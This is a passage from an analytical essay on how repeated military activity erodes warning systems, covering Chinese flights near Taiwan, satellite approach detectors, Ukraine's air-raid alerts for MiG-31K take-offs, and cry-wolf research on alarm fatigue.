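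Mixing the two columns can create a false surge. The ruling party's series rises from 1,738 in 2022 to 4,734 in 2023, apparently because it switches from ADIZ entries to all aircraft. ADIZ entries fell slightly that year. TaiwanPlus' *Why Does China Intrude Into Taiwan's Air Defense Identification Zone?* similarly reports that more than 4,000 aircraft entered the ADIZ in the first nine months of 2025, but 4,251 was the total for all aircraft detected, whether or not they entered the zone. Analysts who trained a detector on such a series would shift its baseline themselves, without any action by China.

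However, the growth up to 2025 was real and often came in steps. In August 2022, China held live-fire drills around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* (Zhang, 2026) reports that near-daily flights close to the island then became normal. China later held the exercises Joint Sword in April 2023, Joint Sword-2024A in May 2024, Joint Sword-2024B in October 2024, Strait Thunder-2025A in April 2025, and Justice Mission 2025 in December 2025.

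In the first half of 2026, however, Taiwan detected fewer than half as many aircraft as a year earlier, and China held no large drills around the island. Connell found no named exercise in October or November either.

### A day with 20 aircraft

In 2020, an average of about one Chinese military aircraft a day entered Taiwan's air defense identification zone (ADIZ). A day with 20 would have broken the year's record of 19, and any reasonable detector trained on that year's data would have raised an alarm.

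By 2025, Taiwan was detecting about 15 aircraft on an average day, so 20 would hardly have stood out. The average fell to 7.7 in the first eleven months of 2026, but 20 was still unremarkable, and six days in November alone had more. The five busiest days of that period had 49, 42, 36, 34 and 33 aircraft. If operators accepted false alarms on about 1% of days, they would set the threshold at 35, which only three of the 334 days exceeded.

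Part of this difference comes from comparing ADIZ entries in 2020 with all aircraft in 2026, but counting only ADIZ entries does not change the result. The November figures and *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) together show at least six days with more than 20 entries from September to November 2026. A detector trained on those 91 days and set to a 1% false alarm rate would not flag another such day.

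A reference fixed in 2020 would avoid this loss of sensitivity, but it would raise an alarm several times a month, and Taiwan could not mobilise each time.

A large enough surge would stand out even against the busiest years. On 14 October 2024, during Joint Sword-2024B, Taiwan counted 153 aircraft, ten times the daily average in 2025. A detector would flag another day like that, but analysts might dismiss the alarm if China had announced an exercise. The exercise would then explain the alarm rather than prevent it, as Egypt's did in 1973.

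A detector that monitors only aircraft can also miss a shift to other forces. While flights fell in 2026, the number of Chinese coast guard and other government ships that Taiwan detected rose from at most 46 a month between January and May to 165 in October. That number fell to 79 in November, but the navy's average presence that month was the highest of the year.

### What the flights might be for

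Tristan Tang, a Taiwan-based analyst quoted by TaiwanPlus, said the main reason for China's record activity in 2025 was probably that it needed more training for a conflict over Taiwan. But Kadidal (2025), in *China sets new records in air-sea operations around Taiwan*, thought the deployments suggested a shift from training towards combat. The two views overlap, because pilots preparing for a war need realistic practice. If training were the main purpose, flights should follow training schedules and the weather more closely than political events.

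Weather clearly affects how many aircraft Taiwan detects. The count was zero from 21 to 24 October 2026, as a typhoon approached. An analyst who did not check the forecast might have looked for a political reason.

Politics also seems to matter. Taiwan counted 82 aircraft over four days in mid-September, the week before China announced a state visit by President Xi Jinping to Washington, but only 15 over the five days during and just after the visit. It detected none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections. These dates fit political signalling, but Connell points out that timing was the only evidence of intent in September. With enough summits, speeches and elections, it is easy to find an event near any rise or fall. Predicting the changes before the events would be a stronger test.

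A third possibility is that China wants to exhaust Taiwan's smaller air force. Every interception uses fuel, flying hours and maintenance, and China can choose when to force one. If this is the aim, we would expect China to fly at awkward times and on routes that Taiwan has to respond to, and it might use cheap drones in place of fighters. The drop in flights in 2026 is evidence against exhaustion as the main aim in the air, though the coast guard may have taken over some of the work.

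China may also be conditioning Taiwan to accept preparations for an attack as routine. FPRI's *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) divides Chinese air activity since 2020 into five phases, each building on the one before. Conditioning would produce that pattern, but so would a growing air force learning to fly harder missions. China halved its flights in 2026, which is odd if it was trying to make a high level of activity seem normal, because the busier period would gradually drop out of the training data of a warning system retrained on the most recent year.

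As with the Channel Dash, the best evidence that China is deliberately getting Taiwan used to its activity would be an order to repeat the activity for that purpose. Counting more flights will not settle the question. Without such an order, analysts could look for repeated steps that have little training value but closely resemble the start of an attack, such as loading ships that never sail. China may also have several aims, and the flights change Taiwan's baseline whatever their purpose.

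### Less time to respond

Taiwanese officials say that China's frequent operations have blurred the line between peace and war and will leave their forces less time to respond (Chung, 2026, *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment*). Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense (2025) has called Chinese "joint combat readiness patrols", in which aircraft and warships operate together, a pretext for harassment. In February 2025, Admiral Samuel Paparo, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, called China's manoeuvres rehearsals and warned that China might soon be able to hide preparations for an attack behind an exercise.

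The danger comes partly from where the forces are. Ships and aircraft already close to Taiwan have less distance to cover, so even an analyst who is not used to their presence would have less time to give warning, and a better detector could not recover that time.

Taiwan has adapted by responding more selectively. In 2021, its defence ministry said it no longer sent up fighters for every approaching aircraft and often tracked them with ground-based missile systems instead. This reduces the strain on pilots, but it also makes the response less visible and more routine.

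Taiwan's exercises now also prepare forces to act on short notice. In June 2026, Taiwan held a five-day Immediate Combat Readiness Exercise to prepare in case China turned its harassment into a full-scale attack, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan staging quick response drill against possible Chinese invasion* (2026). It tested whether units could deploy quickly after receiving orders. In August, the annual Han Kuang exercise presented commanders with enemy movements that did not match the expected scenario. Lee (2026), in *Taiwan launches major war games to test command flexibility*, reports that the exercise mobilised more than 20,000 reservists and practised dispersing fighter jets.

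Forces that can prepare quickly can wait longer for better evidence. If Taiwan needed three days to prepare, it would have to respond to ambiguous Chinese exercises more often than if it needed 12 hours. But Taiwan's readiness drills could alarm China if they looked like preparations for war, and frequent drills would make a real Taiwanese mobilisation harder to recognise.

### Watching for what is costly to repeat

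Analysts can make it harder for an adversary to shape the baseline by giving less weight to activities it can easily repeat, such as patrols, and more to those that are expensive or disruptive. Russia could leave ammunition in Belarus for months, so the stocks soon became weak evidence of when an attack might come. It would have been harder to keep fresh blood supplies there or maintain wartime spending on reserves.

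The value of such a sign depends on how rarely it appears in exercises. Suppose a hypothetical army sends blood to the front before every invasion and during 1 exercise in 20. A blood shipment is then 20 times as likely before an invasion as during an exercise. The ratio falls to 10 if the army sends blood during 2 exercises in 20, and to 2 if it does so during 10. The first few repetitions lower the ratio most, so a useful sign has to be too hard to fake even once or twice.

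Good warning signs of an invasion of Taiwan would include calling up large numbers of reservists, building up blood supplies, and taking hundreds of cargo ships and ferries out of normal trade. China already uses some civilian ferries in landing exercises, so a few of them loading vehicles would be weak evidence. Withdrawing much of the civilian fleet would be harder to rehearse every year because it would disrupt the economy. Similarly, a navy can send most of its nuclear missile submarines to sea at once, but it cannot keep them there for long without disrupting maintenance and crew rotations.

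However, expensive preparations often come late. Reuters published its report about blood supplies on 28 January 2022, 27 days before Russia invaded. China could blockade Taiwan with many of the ships and aircraft it already sends on patrol, and would need far less blood, transport and manpower than for an invasion. Analysts who wait for signs of invasion preparations might therefore get no warning of a blockade.

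## Satellite manoeuvres and the monitoring of orbits

A satellite, like the Chinese ships and aircraft around Taiwan, can move close to a possible target in peacetime and stay until its presence seems normal. According to Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021), satellites would give the United States its first warning of a nuclear attack and are its preferred means of sending a presidential order to use nuclear weapons. An enemy might therefore attack them just before a nuclear strike.

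Most of these satellites are in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km above the equator, where they stay over the same spot on Earth. Others follow Molniya orbits, long ellipses that keep them high above the northern hemisphere for most of each circuit. Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) points out that a missile fired from the ground would need hours to reach such heights, so its target might have time to move away. A weapon already in orbit could strike much sooner. Many ordinary satellites could be used as weapons, because they can manoeuvre precisely enough to collide with another satellite.

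### Following a satellite's routine

Operators monitor a satellite by measuring its position, calculating its orbit and predicting where it should be next. If it is farther from the predicted position than measurement error can explain, it has probably fired its thrusters. Even a weak burn soon becomes detectable. In geostationary orbit, a change in speed of 0.1 metres a second along the satellite's path puts it about 26 km from its predicted position a day later.

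Most manoeuvres are routine. Geostationary satellites drift under the pull of the Sun and Moon, so operators regularly move them back into position, which is called station-keeping. This cycle of drift and correction makes up much of a satellite's pattern of life. A burn fits the pattern if it comes at the usual time and is the usual size, but not if it sends the satellite towards a neighbour.

Software can learn these patterns, but the data vary in quality. *Learning Satellite Pattern-of-Life Identification* (2024) notes that some sources record positions much less often than others. Most public research uses the catalogue of orbits that the US military publishes.

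### What the published detectors have achieved

In 2024, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a competition to identify the patterns of life of geostationary satellites. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) reports that 35 teams submitted more than 367 solutions. The dataset contained 2,402 six-month trajectories, of which 2,000 were simulated. The contest tested how well software recognised kinds of normal behaviour, such as different ways of station-keeping, which is a first step towards noticing abnormal behaviour.

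Agatha, a detector funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, looks for hostile satellites hidden in large constellations. Payload's *Slingshot Aerospace and DARPA's AI Spy Satellite Solution, Agatha* says Agatha was trained on 30 simulated constellations, each covering two years and some including hostile behaviour. Its developer, Slingshot Aerospace, then ran it on real commercial constellations, and the operators confirmed that the satellites it flagged differed from the rest in hardware, mission or operation. This is good evidence that Agatha can find unusual satellites, but it doesn't show how many hostile ones Agatha would miss, since none of the satellites it found was hostile.

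Kurtenbach, Manly and Metzinger (2025), in *Applying Deep Learning to Anomaly Detection of Russian Satellite Activity*, looked for signs of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine in orbit. They trained a separate model for each of 2,544 Russian objects, using four years of data up to 23 August 2021, and counted the observations that each model found abnormal:

| Period | Abnormal observations |
|---|---|
| February to August 2021 | 0.19% |
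| Six months before the invasion | 3.01% |
| Two years after the invasion | 27.83% |

Kurtenbach and colleagues see this as evidence that Russia changed its space operations before the war. But the first period lies inside the training data, which a model usually reproduces well, and the big jump came in September 2021, the first full month after the training data ended. Orbits also change without manoeuvres. Solar activity rose during these years, which thickens the upper atmosphere and increases drag on satellites in low orbits. Most of the 2,544 objects must have been dead, because Russia had only a couple of hundred working satellites.

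One group of anomalies came mainly from a small educational satellite built by a Russian university. It circled the Earth faster and faster until early March 2022, when its anomalies fell sharply, as expected of a satellite falling out of orbit. Running the same method on dead satellites, or on a period not followed by war, would show how much of the increase in anomalies was unrelated to the war.

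The study does illustrate the cost of a frozen baseline. At a rate of 3%, the models flagged about 144 observations a day.

### Detecting an approach

A detector that monitors one satellite at a time can easily miss an approach, because the target may do nothing unusual. *PairWatch* (Kwon and Yoon, 2026) therefore presents a detector that examines pairs. It tracks how fast two satellites close or separate, their relative speed and the angle between their orbits over 14 days. It does not use the distance between them, because an adversary can choose how far away to wait.

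PairWatch gave each of 11 real approaches by Russian inspection satellites a higher score than any of the 82 harmless pairs in the main comparison, so a single threshold could separate the two groups perfectly. A standard detector that examined satellites one at a time did worse than guessing. PairWatch also gave a high score to a Chinese satellite's approach to a defunct navigation satellite, though it had never trained on Chinese cases.

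The perfect separation is less secure than it looks. Kwon and Yoon report that it held in every random resample of their data, but resampling scores that don't overlap can't make them overlap. They also chose the threshold using the test results. Even if they had fixed it beforehand, zero false alarms in 82 harmless cases would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.6%. They propose scanning 60,000 pairs at a time, and that rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms per scan.

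PairWatch did little better than chance at telling the Russian approaches from the close formation flying of TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two German radar satellites that work together. A harmless formation and a hostile inspection can therefore look almost the same in the public orbital data, although operators could exempt this particular pair.

### Satellites that approach and linger

Russia's two Luch satellites, launched in 2014 and 2023, have spent years moving from one geostationary satellite to another. According to The Space Review, they typically stop about 0.1 degrees of longitude (roughly 74 km) away. RAND's *How Russia Is Intercepting Communications from European Satellites* (2026) reports that they have shadowed the same satellites for months and sometimes come within 5 km.

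Eavesdropping explains this well, because a satellite near its target can pick up signals sent from the ground. RAND considers the Luch satellites surveillance craft rather than weapons, but adds that they have probably intercepted the commands that control their targets. Russia could try to imitate those commands later.

Governments and companies have not accepted the visits as normal. Meduza's *From Cold War interceptors to Ukraine* (2026) recounts that the satellite company Intelsat complained in 2015 and that France's defence minister called an approach to a French-Italian military satellite espionage in 2018. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, protested in 2025 that both Luch satellites were tracking Intelsat satellites used by the German military (PBS's *Russia is tracking two satellites used by Germany's military, defense minister says*). The first Luch retired that October.

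In low orbit, the Russian satellite Cosmos 2543 came within 20 km of the American reconnaissance satellite USA 245 in January 2020. The Space Review reports that in July of that year, near another Russian satellite, it released an object at 140 to 186 metres a second. Cosmos 2558 began shadowing another American satellite, USA 326, in 2022, and in June 2025 it released a smaller craft that moved closer. DeAnna Burt, then a senior US Space Force officer, told RFE/RL that the Americans believed the smaller craft was a "kinetic kill vehicle", one that destroys its target by hitting it.

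This is the closest orbital parallel to a long, harmless routine followed by a threatening change. But the routine didn't hide the change, because the Americans noticed that a new object had appeared.

Specialists disagree about the purpose of such missions. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet*, updated in July 2026, lists probable Russian anti-satellite prototypes launched in five years, the latest in 2025. Samson (2026) concludes in *Russian Military and Intelligence Rendezvous and Proximity Operations Fact Sheet* that the approaches are mainly for collecting intelligence and that nobody has confirmed a deployed weapon. Both could be right about different satellites. Neither account is evidence that Russia repeats approaches to make them seem normal.

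Some of China's close approaches are useful engineering work. In 2022 its satellite SJ-21 towed a dead navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit, and the Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) describes a 2025 Chinese operation as a likely refuelling experiment. US officials described another set of manoeuvres, by five Chinese spacecraft, as practice for "dogfighting". Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, disputes the label, arguing that all five were China's own and that their movements were not evidence of preparation for combat.

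American GSSAP inspection satellites have also come within 10 km of other satellites, though RAND says they usually pass by instead of lingering. In 2025, American satellites approached British and French ones by agreement. As refuelling and inspection become common, close approaches will look more normal even if nobody intends to deceive.

### After a dozen harmless approaches

Suppose a foreign satellite visits a geostationary warning satellite 12 times over several years. Each time it stops about 74 km away, stays for a few weeks and leaves. At first, the detector flags anything that comes within 700 km. Then its operators let it learn from the visits. If the stopping distances have a standard deviation of 10 km, and the new threshold is set 3 standard deviations below the average distance, the detector will ignore anything that stays more than 44 km away.

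The detector has learned where this satellite usually stops, but it has little evidence about whether the next visit will be peaceful. Even if each visit had a 10% chance of being an attack, there would be a 28% chance of seeing 12 peaceful visits in a row. An owner saving the satellite for a major war would also keep every earlier visit peaceful.

The time left for a response depends on distance and speed. Carnegie Endowment estimates that a satellite could cross 700 km in about a day using little fuel, or in six hours using as much as a communications satellite spends on station-keeping in a year. The six-hour crossing implies an average speed of about 32 metres a second. The last column uses the speed of the object that Cosmos 2543 released:

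| Starting distance | Time at 32 metres a second | Time at 140 to 186 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 6 hours | 63 to 83 minutes |
| 250 km | 2 hours | 22 to 30 minutes |
| 74 km | 38 minutes | 7 to 9 minutes |
| 5 km | 2.6 minutes | 27 to 36 seconds |

These are rough figures for straight-line travel. The last column is hypothetical for a geostationary target because the Russian release took place in low orbit.

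At the slower speed, the satellite takes nearly five and a half of the six hours to get from 700 km to 74 km. Once the detector treats that part of the journey as normal, the operators lose that much warning. The final 38 minutes would still look unusual, because none of the 12 visits included a sudden dash at the target, but someone has to be watching to notice. The Carnegie Endowment suggests checking nearby satellites every two or three hours, which would be adequate for a satellite 700 km away but could miss the whole attack from 74 km.

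A better detector would help only a little, since most of the danger comes from letting another satellite stay so close. Operators could watch the nearby satellite continuously or move their own satellite away, though moving uses fuel and may interrupt its work.

### Reasons for less concern

Satellites are much harder to hide than trucks because they follow known physics between engine burns and several countries and companies track them. An attacker would probably need to disable several satellites to blind a missile-warning system, and a dozen earlier approaches by one satellite would not make simultaneous approaches to several warning satellites look normal.

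Fuel is another constraint, because a satellite that runs out cannot manoeuvre. In May 2026, Russia moved four new military satellites close to a commercial radar satellite that supplies images to Ukraine. RUSI's *Checkmate?* argues that Russia was unlikely to use so much fuel for intimidation alone. Heavy fuel use can therefore be a useful warning sign, as the blood supplies near Ukraine were in 2022.

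This argument is weaker in geostationary orbit. Starting and stopping a drift of one degree of longitude (about 740 km) a day takes a total change in speed of only 6 metres a second, whereas station-keeping typically takes about 50 metres a second each year. The first Luch had enough fuel to keep visiting other satellites for about a decade. In low orbit, changing the plane of an orbit takes far more fuel, so it is more efficient to launch a satellite directly into its target's plane, and the launch itself then gives some warning.

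### Distance limits and advance notice

Repeated approaches can't shift a fixed distance limit, because it doesn't depend on a learned baseline. The Carnegie Endowment proposes that China, Russia and the United States keep their satellites at least 700 km from one another's declared satellites in geostationary and Molniya orbits. A satellite moving to a new position could enter this zone after 24 hours' notice, but it would have to stay at least 250 km away. Each country could have only one satellite at a time within another country's zones, so approaching several satellites at once would be a clear violation.

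The zones would be fairly easy to set up, since in January 2021 the three countries would have had to move only seven geostationary satellites. The zones would also reduce false alarms, because in a war even a routine change of position near a nuclear communications satellite could look like the start of an attack.

The proposal would not cover most of the approaches described above. It applies only to satellites owned by the three governments, so Luch could still park beside Intelsat's, and it doesn't apply in low orbit, where Cosmos 2558 shadowed USA 326. It would also stop American inspection satellites from approaching declared Russian and Chinese ones, and the United States might not want to give up those inspections.

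A state could give false notice of an approach, as it could of an exercise, though trackers could check the notice against the satellite's path. A state that often used the exception for repositioning could also make approaches to within 250 km seem routine. From that distance, a satellite moving at the slower speed in the table would reach its target in about two hours.

States have not agreed on how close one satellite may come to another, and Raju notes that international law contains no explicit duty to give notice of an approach or keep a certain distance. A UN working group on preventing an arms race in space spent its first session, in April 2025, arguing over procedure. A government could still set its own alarm to go off when another satellite comes within 700 km, but every harmless visit would then trigger it, and the visiting satellite's operator would have broken no commitment.

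## Russian jet take-offs and Ukraine's air-raid alarms

Ukraine has a fixed alarm of this kind. When a Russian MiG-31K fighter takes off, the Ukrainian air force normally declares an air-raid alert for the whole country. The jet can carry the Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile with a range of up to 2,000 km, according to *Four years of full-scale war in five graphs* (2026). The missile can hit most of Ukraine within minutes, so an alert issued only after launch would leave people very little time to find shelter.

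Harmless take-offs can't change this rule, but Russia can set off the alarm at any time by sending up one aircraft, even if it is unarmed and stays in Russian airspace. Hackers can also raise false alarms, as they did through the Russian emergency ministry's app in November 2026 (Militarnyi, *Russia’s Emergency Services App Hit by Cyberattack*, 2026), but they have to break into a system first.

Ukraine can't itself see Russian jets take off far from the border. Its air force relies on its own intelligence and on reports from partner countries, spokesman Yurii Ihnat explained in November 2023 in RBC-Ukraine's *Russia keeps MiG in sky for hours*. The air force doesn't declare an alert if it knows for certain that a jet has no missile, but often it doesn't know.

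### Take-offs and launches

Complete yearly counts of take-offs are hard to find. In 2023, Espreso quoted Ukraine's General Staff as saying that a MiG-31K took off almost every day. *Air-raid warnings issued three times due to MiG fighters taking off* (Romanenko, 2023) describes three alerts on 7 March 2023, and *Fourth air-raid warning of the day issued in Ukraine* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2024) covers a day with four. Euromaidan Press relayed a BBC News Russian count for early 2025. The launch figures below come from *Hypersonic "Kinzhal" missiles have been used at least 44 times* (2026), published on the Russian site www1.ru.

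| Year | MiG-31K take-offs or alerts | Reports of Kinzhal use |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No figure | 3 |
| 2023 | Take-offs almost every day at times | 2 |
| 2024 | Up to four alerts in a day | 14 |
| 2025 | Three alerts from 1 January to 20 February, none followed by a strike | 23 |
| 2026 | No figure | At least 2 by March |

The last column counts reports, and one report can cover several missiles. The Ukrainian air force says it had shot down 86 Kinzhals by February 2026 (ArmyInform's *Nearly 45,000 Shaheds and more than 500 Iskanders*, 2026), almost twice the total number of reports. The figure for 2023 is certainly too low, since Ukraine reported Kinzhal attacks on 9 March, 4 May and 16 May that year.

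Totals for all air-raid alerts don't help much. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reports at least 19,000 for 2025, but that figure includes alerts for drones and other threats, and it appears to count each region's alerts separately.

Suppose a MiG-31K took off 300 times in a year and launched missiles on 14 of those flights. About 1 alert in 21 would precede a launch. Most alerts would be false, but the real ones would be too common to ignore. On 28 July 2025, a day with three alerts, Ukraine's air force reported fast-moving targets heading for Kyiv and regions to its west (Balachuk, 2025, *Third air-raid warning in one day in Ukraine*).

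### The long alerts of late 2023

At first the jets usually landed soon after take-off, and an alert lasted about 20 minutes on average. By November 2023, alerts were lasting more than two and a half hours because the jets had begun to refuel in the air (Telishevska, *Zelensky instructed to change the approach to alarms*). Schools and many businesses stopped work during each alert. When Russia threatens to fire ballistic missiles from the ground, Ukraine alerts only the regions within range, but a Kinzhal missile launched from a jet can reach any region (Ukrainska Pravda, *Long air-raid warnings because of MiG take-offs*).

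On 17 November, President Zelensky told the government and the military to find a response that would not paralyse the country for hours, arguing that Ukraine's air defences had improved enough to allow one. But the air force would not relax its warnings. In Ukrinform's *No right to take risks*, Ihnat explained that intelligence sometimes showed the jet was carrying a missile and sometimes showed it was not, and that sometimes there was no intelligence.

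Zelensky had to weigh the missile threat against the harm to the economy and schools, while the air force was mainly responsible for the warning. The air force would be blamed if it withheld an alert and a missile killed people, but not if a false alarm cost children a morning of school. An organisation in that position will tend to accept many false alarms.

On average, the alerts took up less time than the complaints of that month suggest. A nationwide alert also sounds in Lviv, in the far west, where few other threats reach. Dengi.ua's *Air Raid Alerts* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the newspaper Ekonomichna Pravda, implies that alerts of any kind took up just under 3% of Lviv's working hours in 2023, or about 15 minutes a day. Alerts for MiG-31K flights can't have taken up more than that. But the time came in large blocks, and one three-hour alert can use up most of a school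 day.

### Training or provocation

Ihnat said that Russia knew Ukraine would react to the flights and knew what restrictions would follow (Ukrainian News' *Air Force explains why russians began to take MiG-31K to sky*). But he thought the flights were probably for training, because crews have to practise taking off and flying to the point where they would launch a missile. Zelensky, however, said that Russia was deliberately keeping the jets in the air to damage the economy and spread panic.

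Even if Russia knew the flights would cause disruption, it may have ordered them for training and merely welcomed that effect. Ihnat pointed out that the jets' bases are close enough to attack Ukraine without refuelling, so the refuelling could have been a provocation, but it could also have been practice for more distant missions. Flights concentrated in working hours would also prove little, since air crews train during the day.

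A better test, which Ukraine has understandably not tried, would be to stop declaring these alerts. Flights meant to disrupt the country should then become rarer, while training flights should continue.

The pause in early 2025 is some evidence against a sustained campaign to trigger alarms. There were no MiG-31K alerts between 28 January and at least 20 February, although Russia attacked with drones every day. The BBC suggested that parts of the aircraft might have worn out. Ihnat thought the weather, operational planning or a wish to stockpile missiles was more likely.

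Engine wear somewhat limits how often Russia can use the tactic. A 2023 survey of the world's armed forces identified only 12 MiG-31Ks, and research cited by Euromaidan Press found that their engines begin to degrade after 350 hours. If the 12 jets shared one three-hour flight a day, each would fly about 91 hours a year and reach 350 in just under four years. Russia has spare engines, so it could sustain this, but it could not keep several jets in the air all day for years.

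### The rule in 2026

Three years after Zelensky's instruction, a MiG-31K take-off still triggers a nationwide alert. 24 Канал's *Уперше за довгий час* (2026) described the take-off on 4 August as the first in a long time. Another followed on 15 September (24 Канал, *Росія підняла у повітря МіГ-31К*, 2026). Багровий's *МіГ-31К* (2026) explained the same rule on 2 December.

By then, drones had become a much bigger source of alerts. In late August, Russia switched from massed night attacks to sending jet-powered drones at Ukrainian cities almost every hour (The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest* (2026)). Kyiv had about ten alerts a day, according to Teraz.sk's *Ukrajina zmení systém varovania pred ruskými vzdušnými útokmi* (2026). Viktor Kevliuk, a Ukrainian reserve colonel, thought Russia wanted to hit targets and also keep air-defence crews constantly ready.

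The drones that set off these alarms are really attacking, so an adversary already at war can exhaust people without faking a threat. In peacetime, a state would have to rely on flights that look dangerous but do no harm.

### How people responded in 2022

The best evidence on how Ukrainians reacted to repeated alerts comes from Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak's *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (2023). They matched more than 3,000 alerts between March and September 2022 with location data from 17 million mobile devices, which covered about 60% of Ukrainians with a connected device. They compared how far the devices moved, minute by minute, before and after each alert.

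Movement barely changed in the ten minutes before an alert and rose sharply after it, so people were probably reacting to the alert itself. The response was strong from March to June but much weaker from July to September.

Van Dijcke and colleagues estimate that the movement prevented between 1,269 and 1,617 civilian casualties, equal to 35% to 45% of the casualties that did occur. By that estimate, for every 100 people killed or injured, another 35 to 45 escaped harm, so the alerts prevented 26% to 31% of the casualties that would otherwise have happened.

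They also estimate that a response as strong as the early one would have prevented another 8% to 15% of the observed casualties. Their figures imply about 3,600 observed casualties, so that is roughly 290 to 540 people. All these estimates assume that the link between movement and casualties in the first months was causal and stayed the same later, which is hard to verify.

### Why the response weakened

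Van Dijcke and colleagues used the phones' altitude readings to check whether people were moving less because they had found shelter closer by. Early in the war, phones moved downwards after an alert, as they would if people were going to basements. By late summer, this had almost stopped. Some people may instead have stayed indoors with two walls between them and the street, as the government advised. But the response fell just as much among people who were away from home or already on the move, who were less able to do this.

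False alarms were another possible cause of the declining response to alerts. Van Dijcke and colleagues grouped alerts by how often recent alerts in the same area had been false. The response fell about equally where false alarms were common and where they were rarer, which is good evidence that people were not carefully tracking the local false alarm rate.

It does not rule out a broader cry-wolf effect. If most alerts passed without harm in both groups, people everywhere could have learned that an alert usually did not mean danger for them. They may also have judged the alerts by national news or what friends told them.

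Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue was the main cause of the falling response, because the response fell further where people had recently spent more hours under alert, but they call this difference marginal. More hours under alert also give people more chances to learn that they usually come to no harm, so the comparison can't separate fatigue from learning.

Ignoring an alert can be sensible for one person. About 3,600 casualties over some 3,000 alerts is roughly one per alert, and a typical Ukrainian region has more than a million people. The average risk from a single alert was therefore around one in a million, though it was much higher in some places. Someone who has lost several nights' sleep may reasonably stay in bed, but some people are killed when millions make the same choice.

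People seem to have responded to how much danger they felt. Those 275 km farther from the front line responded about half as strongly. Van Dijcke and colleagues attribute this to perceived danger, arguing that the chance of a strike varies little within an alert region. That is doubtful near the front, where short-range weapons can reach some towns but not others, so part of the difference could reflect accurate judgement of the risk.

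The most plausible explanation is some mixture of fatigue and learning, which laboratory and control-room studies are better suited to separating. The phone data end more than a year before the long MiG-31K alerts of late 2023, so they can't show how people responded to those. If hours under alert matter more than the number of false alarms, a refuelled jet that circles for three hours would do more harm than one that lands after 20 minutes.

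### Regional and graded alerts

Ukraine has reduced the time people spend under alert by warning smaller areas. The Dengi.ua summary compares the share of working hours that five cities spent under alert with the share if each city had followed every alert in its surrounding region:

| City | Actual share | Share with region-wide alerts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv | 3.8% | 14.3% | 73% |
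| Dnipro | 22% | 97.6% | 77% |
| Zaporizhzhia | 56% | 83.3% | 33% |
| Kharkiv | 63.2% | 86.3% | 27% |
| Sumy | 72% | 81.7% | 12% |

The gains are very large in Dnipro and Kyiv but small in Sumy, which is close to the Russian border and under threat most of the time. The figures cover only the first half of 2026, before the hourly drone attacks on Kyiv. They measure hours saved, so they leave out any strikes that hit a city after officials decided not to alert it.

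Smaller alert areas can't help with the MiG-31K, because its missile could be heading anywhere, but grading the alerts might. On 2 September 2026, Zelensky announced a two-level system (Heins, *Zelensky announces new air alert system as Russia strikes Kyiv*, 2026). Yellow is mainly for drones, red is for missiles and massed attacks, and each region gets its own level (24 Канал, *В Украине изменят систему воздушной тревоги*, 2026). Kyiv has also introduced separate messages for different threats (Трохимчук, *У Києві запровадили диференційоване оповіщення про повітряні загрози*).

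The phone study gives some reason to expect this to work. On days when the government also issued special nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence, people responded about 50% more strongly to ordinary alerts. But those warnings were rare and came around major public holidays. A red alert that sounded every day could lose its effect, and people might start to treat yellow alerts as safe, even though drones also kill people.

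A take-off is a missile threat, so it would presumably count as red, and Russia could still trigger the highest level with one unarmed jet. Ukraine could instead declare yellow at take-off and red only when it detects a launch. Shops and schools could then stay open during most flights, but people would have only minutes to take cover from a real missile. That might be enough time for someone living above a shelter but not for a hospital, which could start moving its patients at yellow while offices carried on working.

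Nuclear commanders would face a harder version of this choice. Russia has no reason to feel threatened when Ukrainians go to their basements, but a nuclear-armed state that dispersed its bombers at every alarm could provoke the attack it feared. The commanders' first response to an alarm would have to be harmless, such as calling in more analysts.

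## When false alarms breed neglect and when they do not

Ukrainians reacted less to air-raid alerts as the war went on, but phone data could not separate tiredness from a reasonable judgement that most alerts would pass harmlessly. Laboratory studies can better separate the two because the researcher controls how often an alarm is true.

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz told volunteers to expect something unpleasant, such as an electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. The second threat usually frightened them less, judging by bodily signs such as heart rate. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) cites this work and adds that people take fewer precautions over time against hazards with many false alarms.

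Fear does not reliably predict whether people will act on a warning, since a duty officer can follow a checklist without being afraid. Cancelling a warning does not always calm people, either. During a false missile alert in Hawaii in 2018, people waited 38 minutes for the all-clear. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine found that the anxiety people expressed on Twitter persisted after officials corrected the mistake, and that some people doubted the corrections.

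### Answering alarms as often as they are true

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss (1993) measured how 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted their work on other tasks. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a habit called probability matching. The other 10% answered all of them or none.

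(The percentages in these studies are shares of alarms, whereas the false alarm rate is a share of harmless events.)

Probability matching would help an adversary who provokes false alarms. Suppose half of all alarms are real and operators answer half of them. If the adversary doubles the number of alarms by adding false ones, only a quarter are real. Operators who match their response rate to this share, but can't tell real alarms from false ones, will then answer only a quarter of the real ones.

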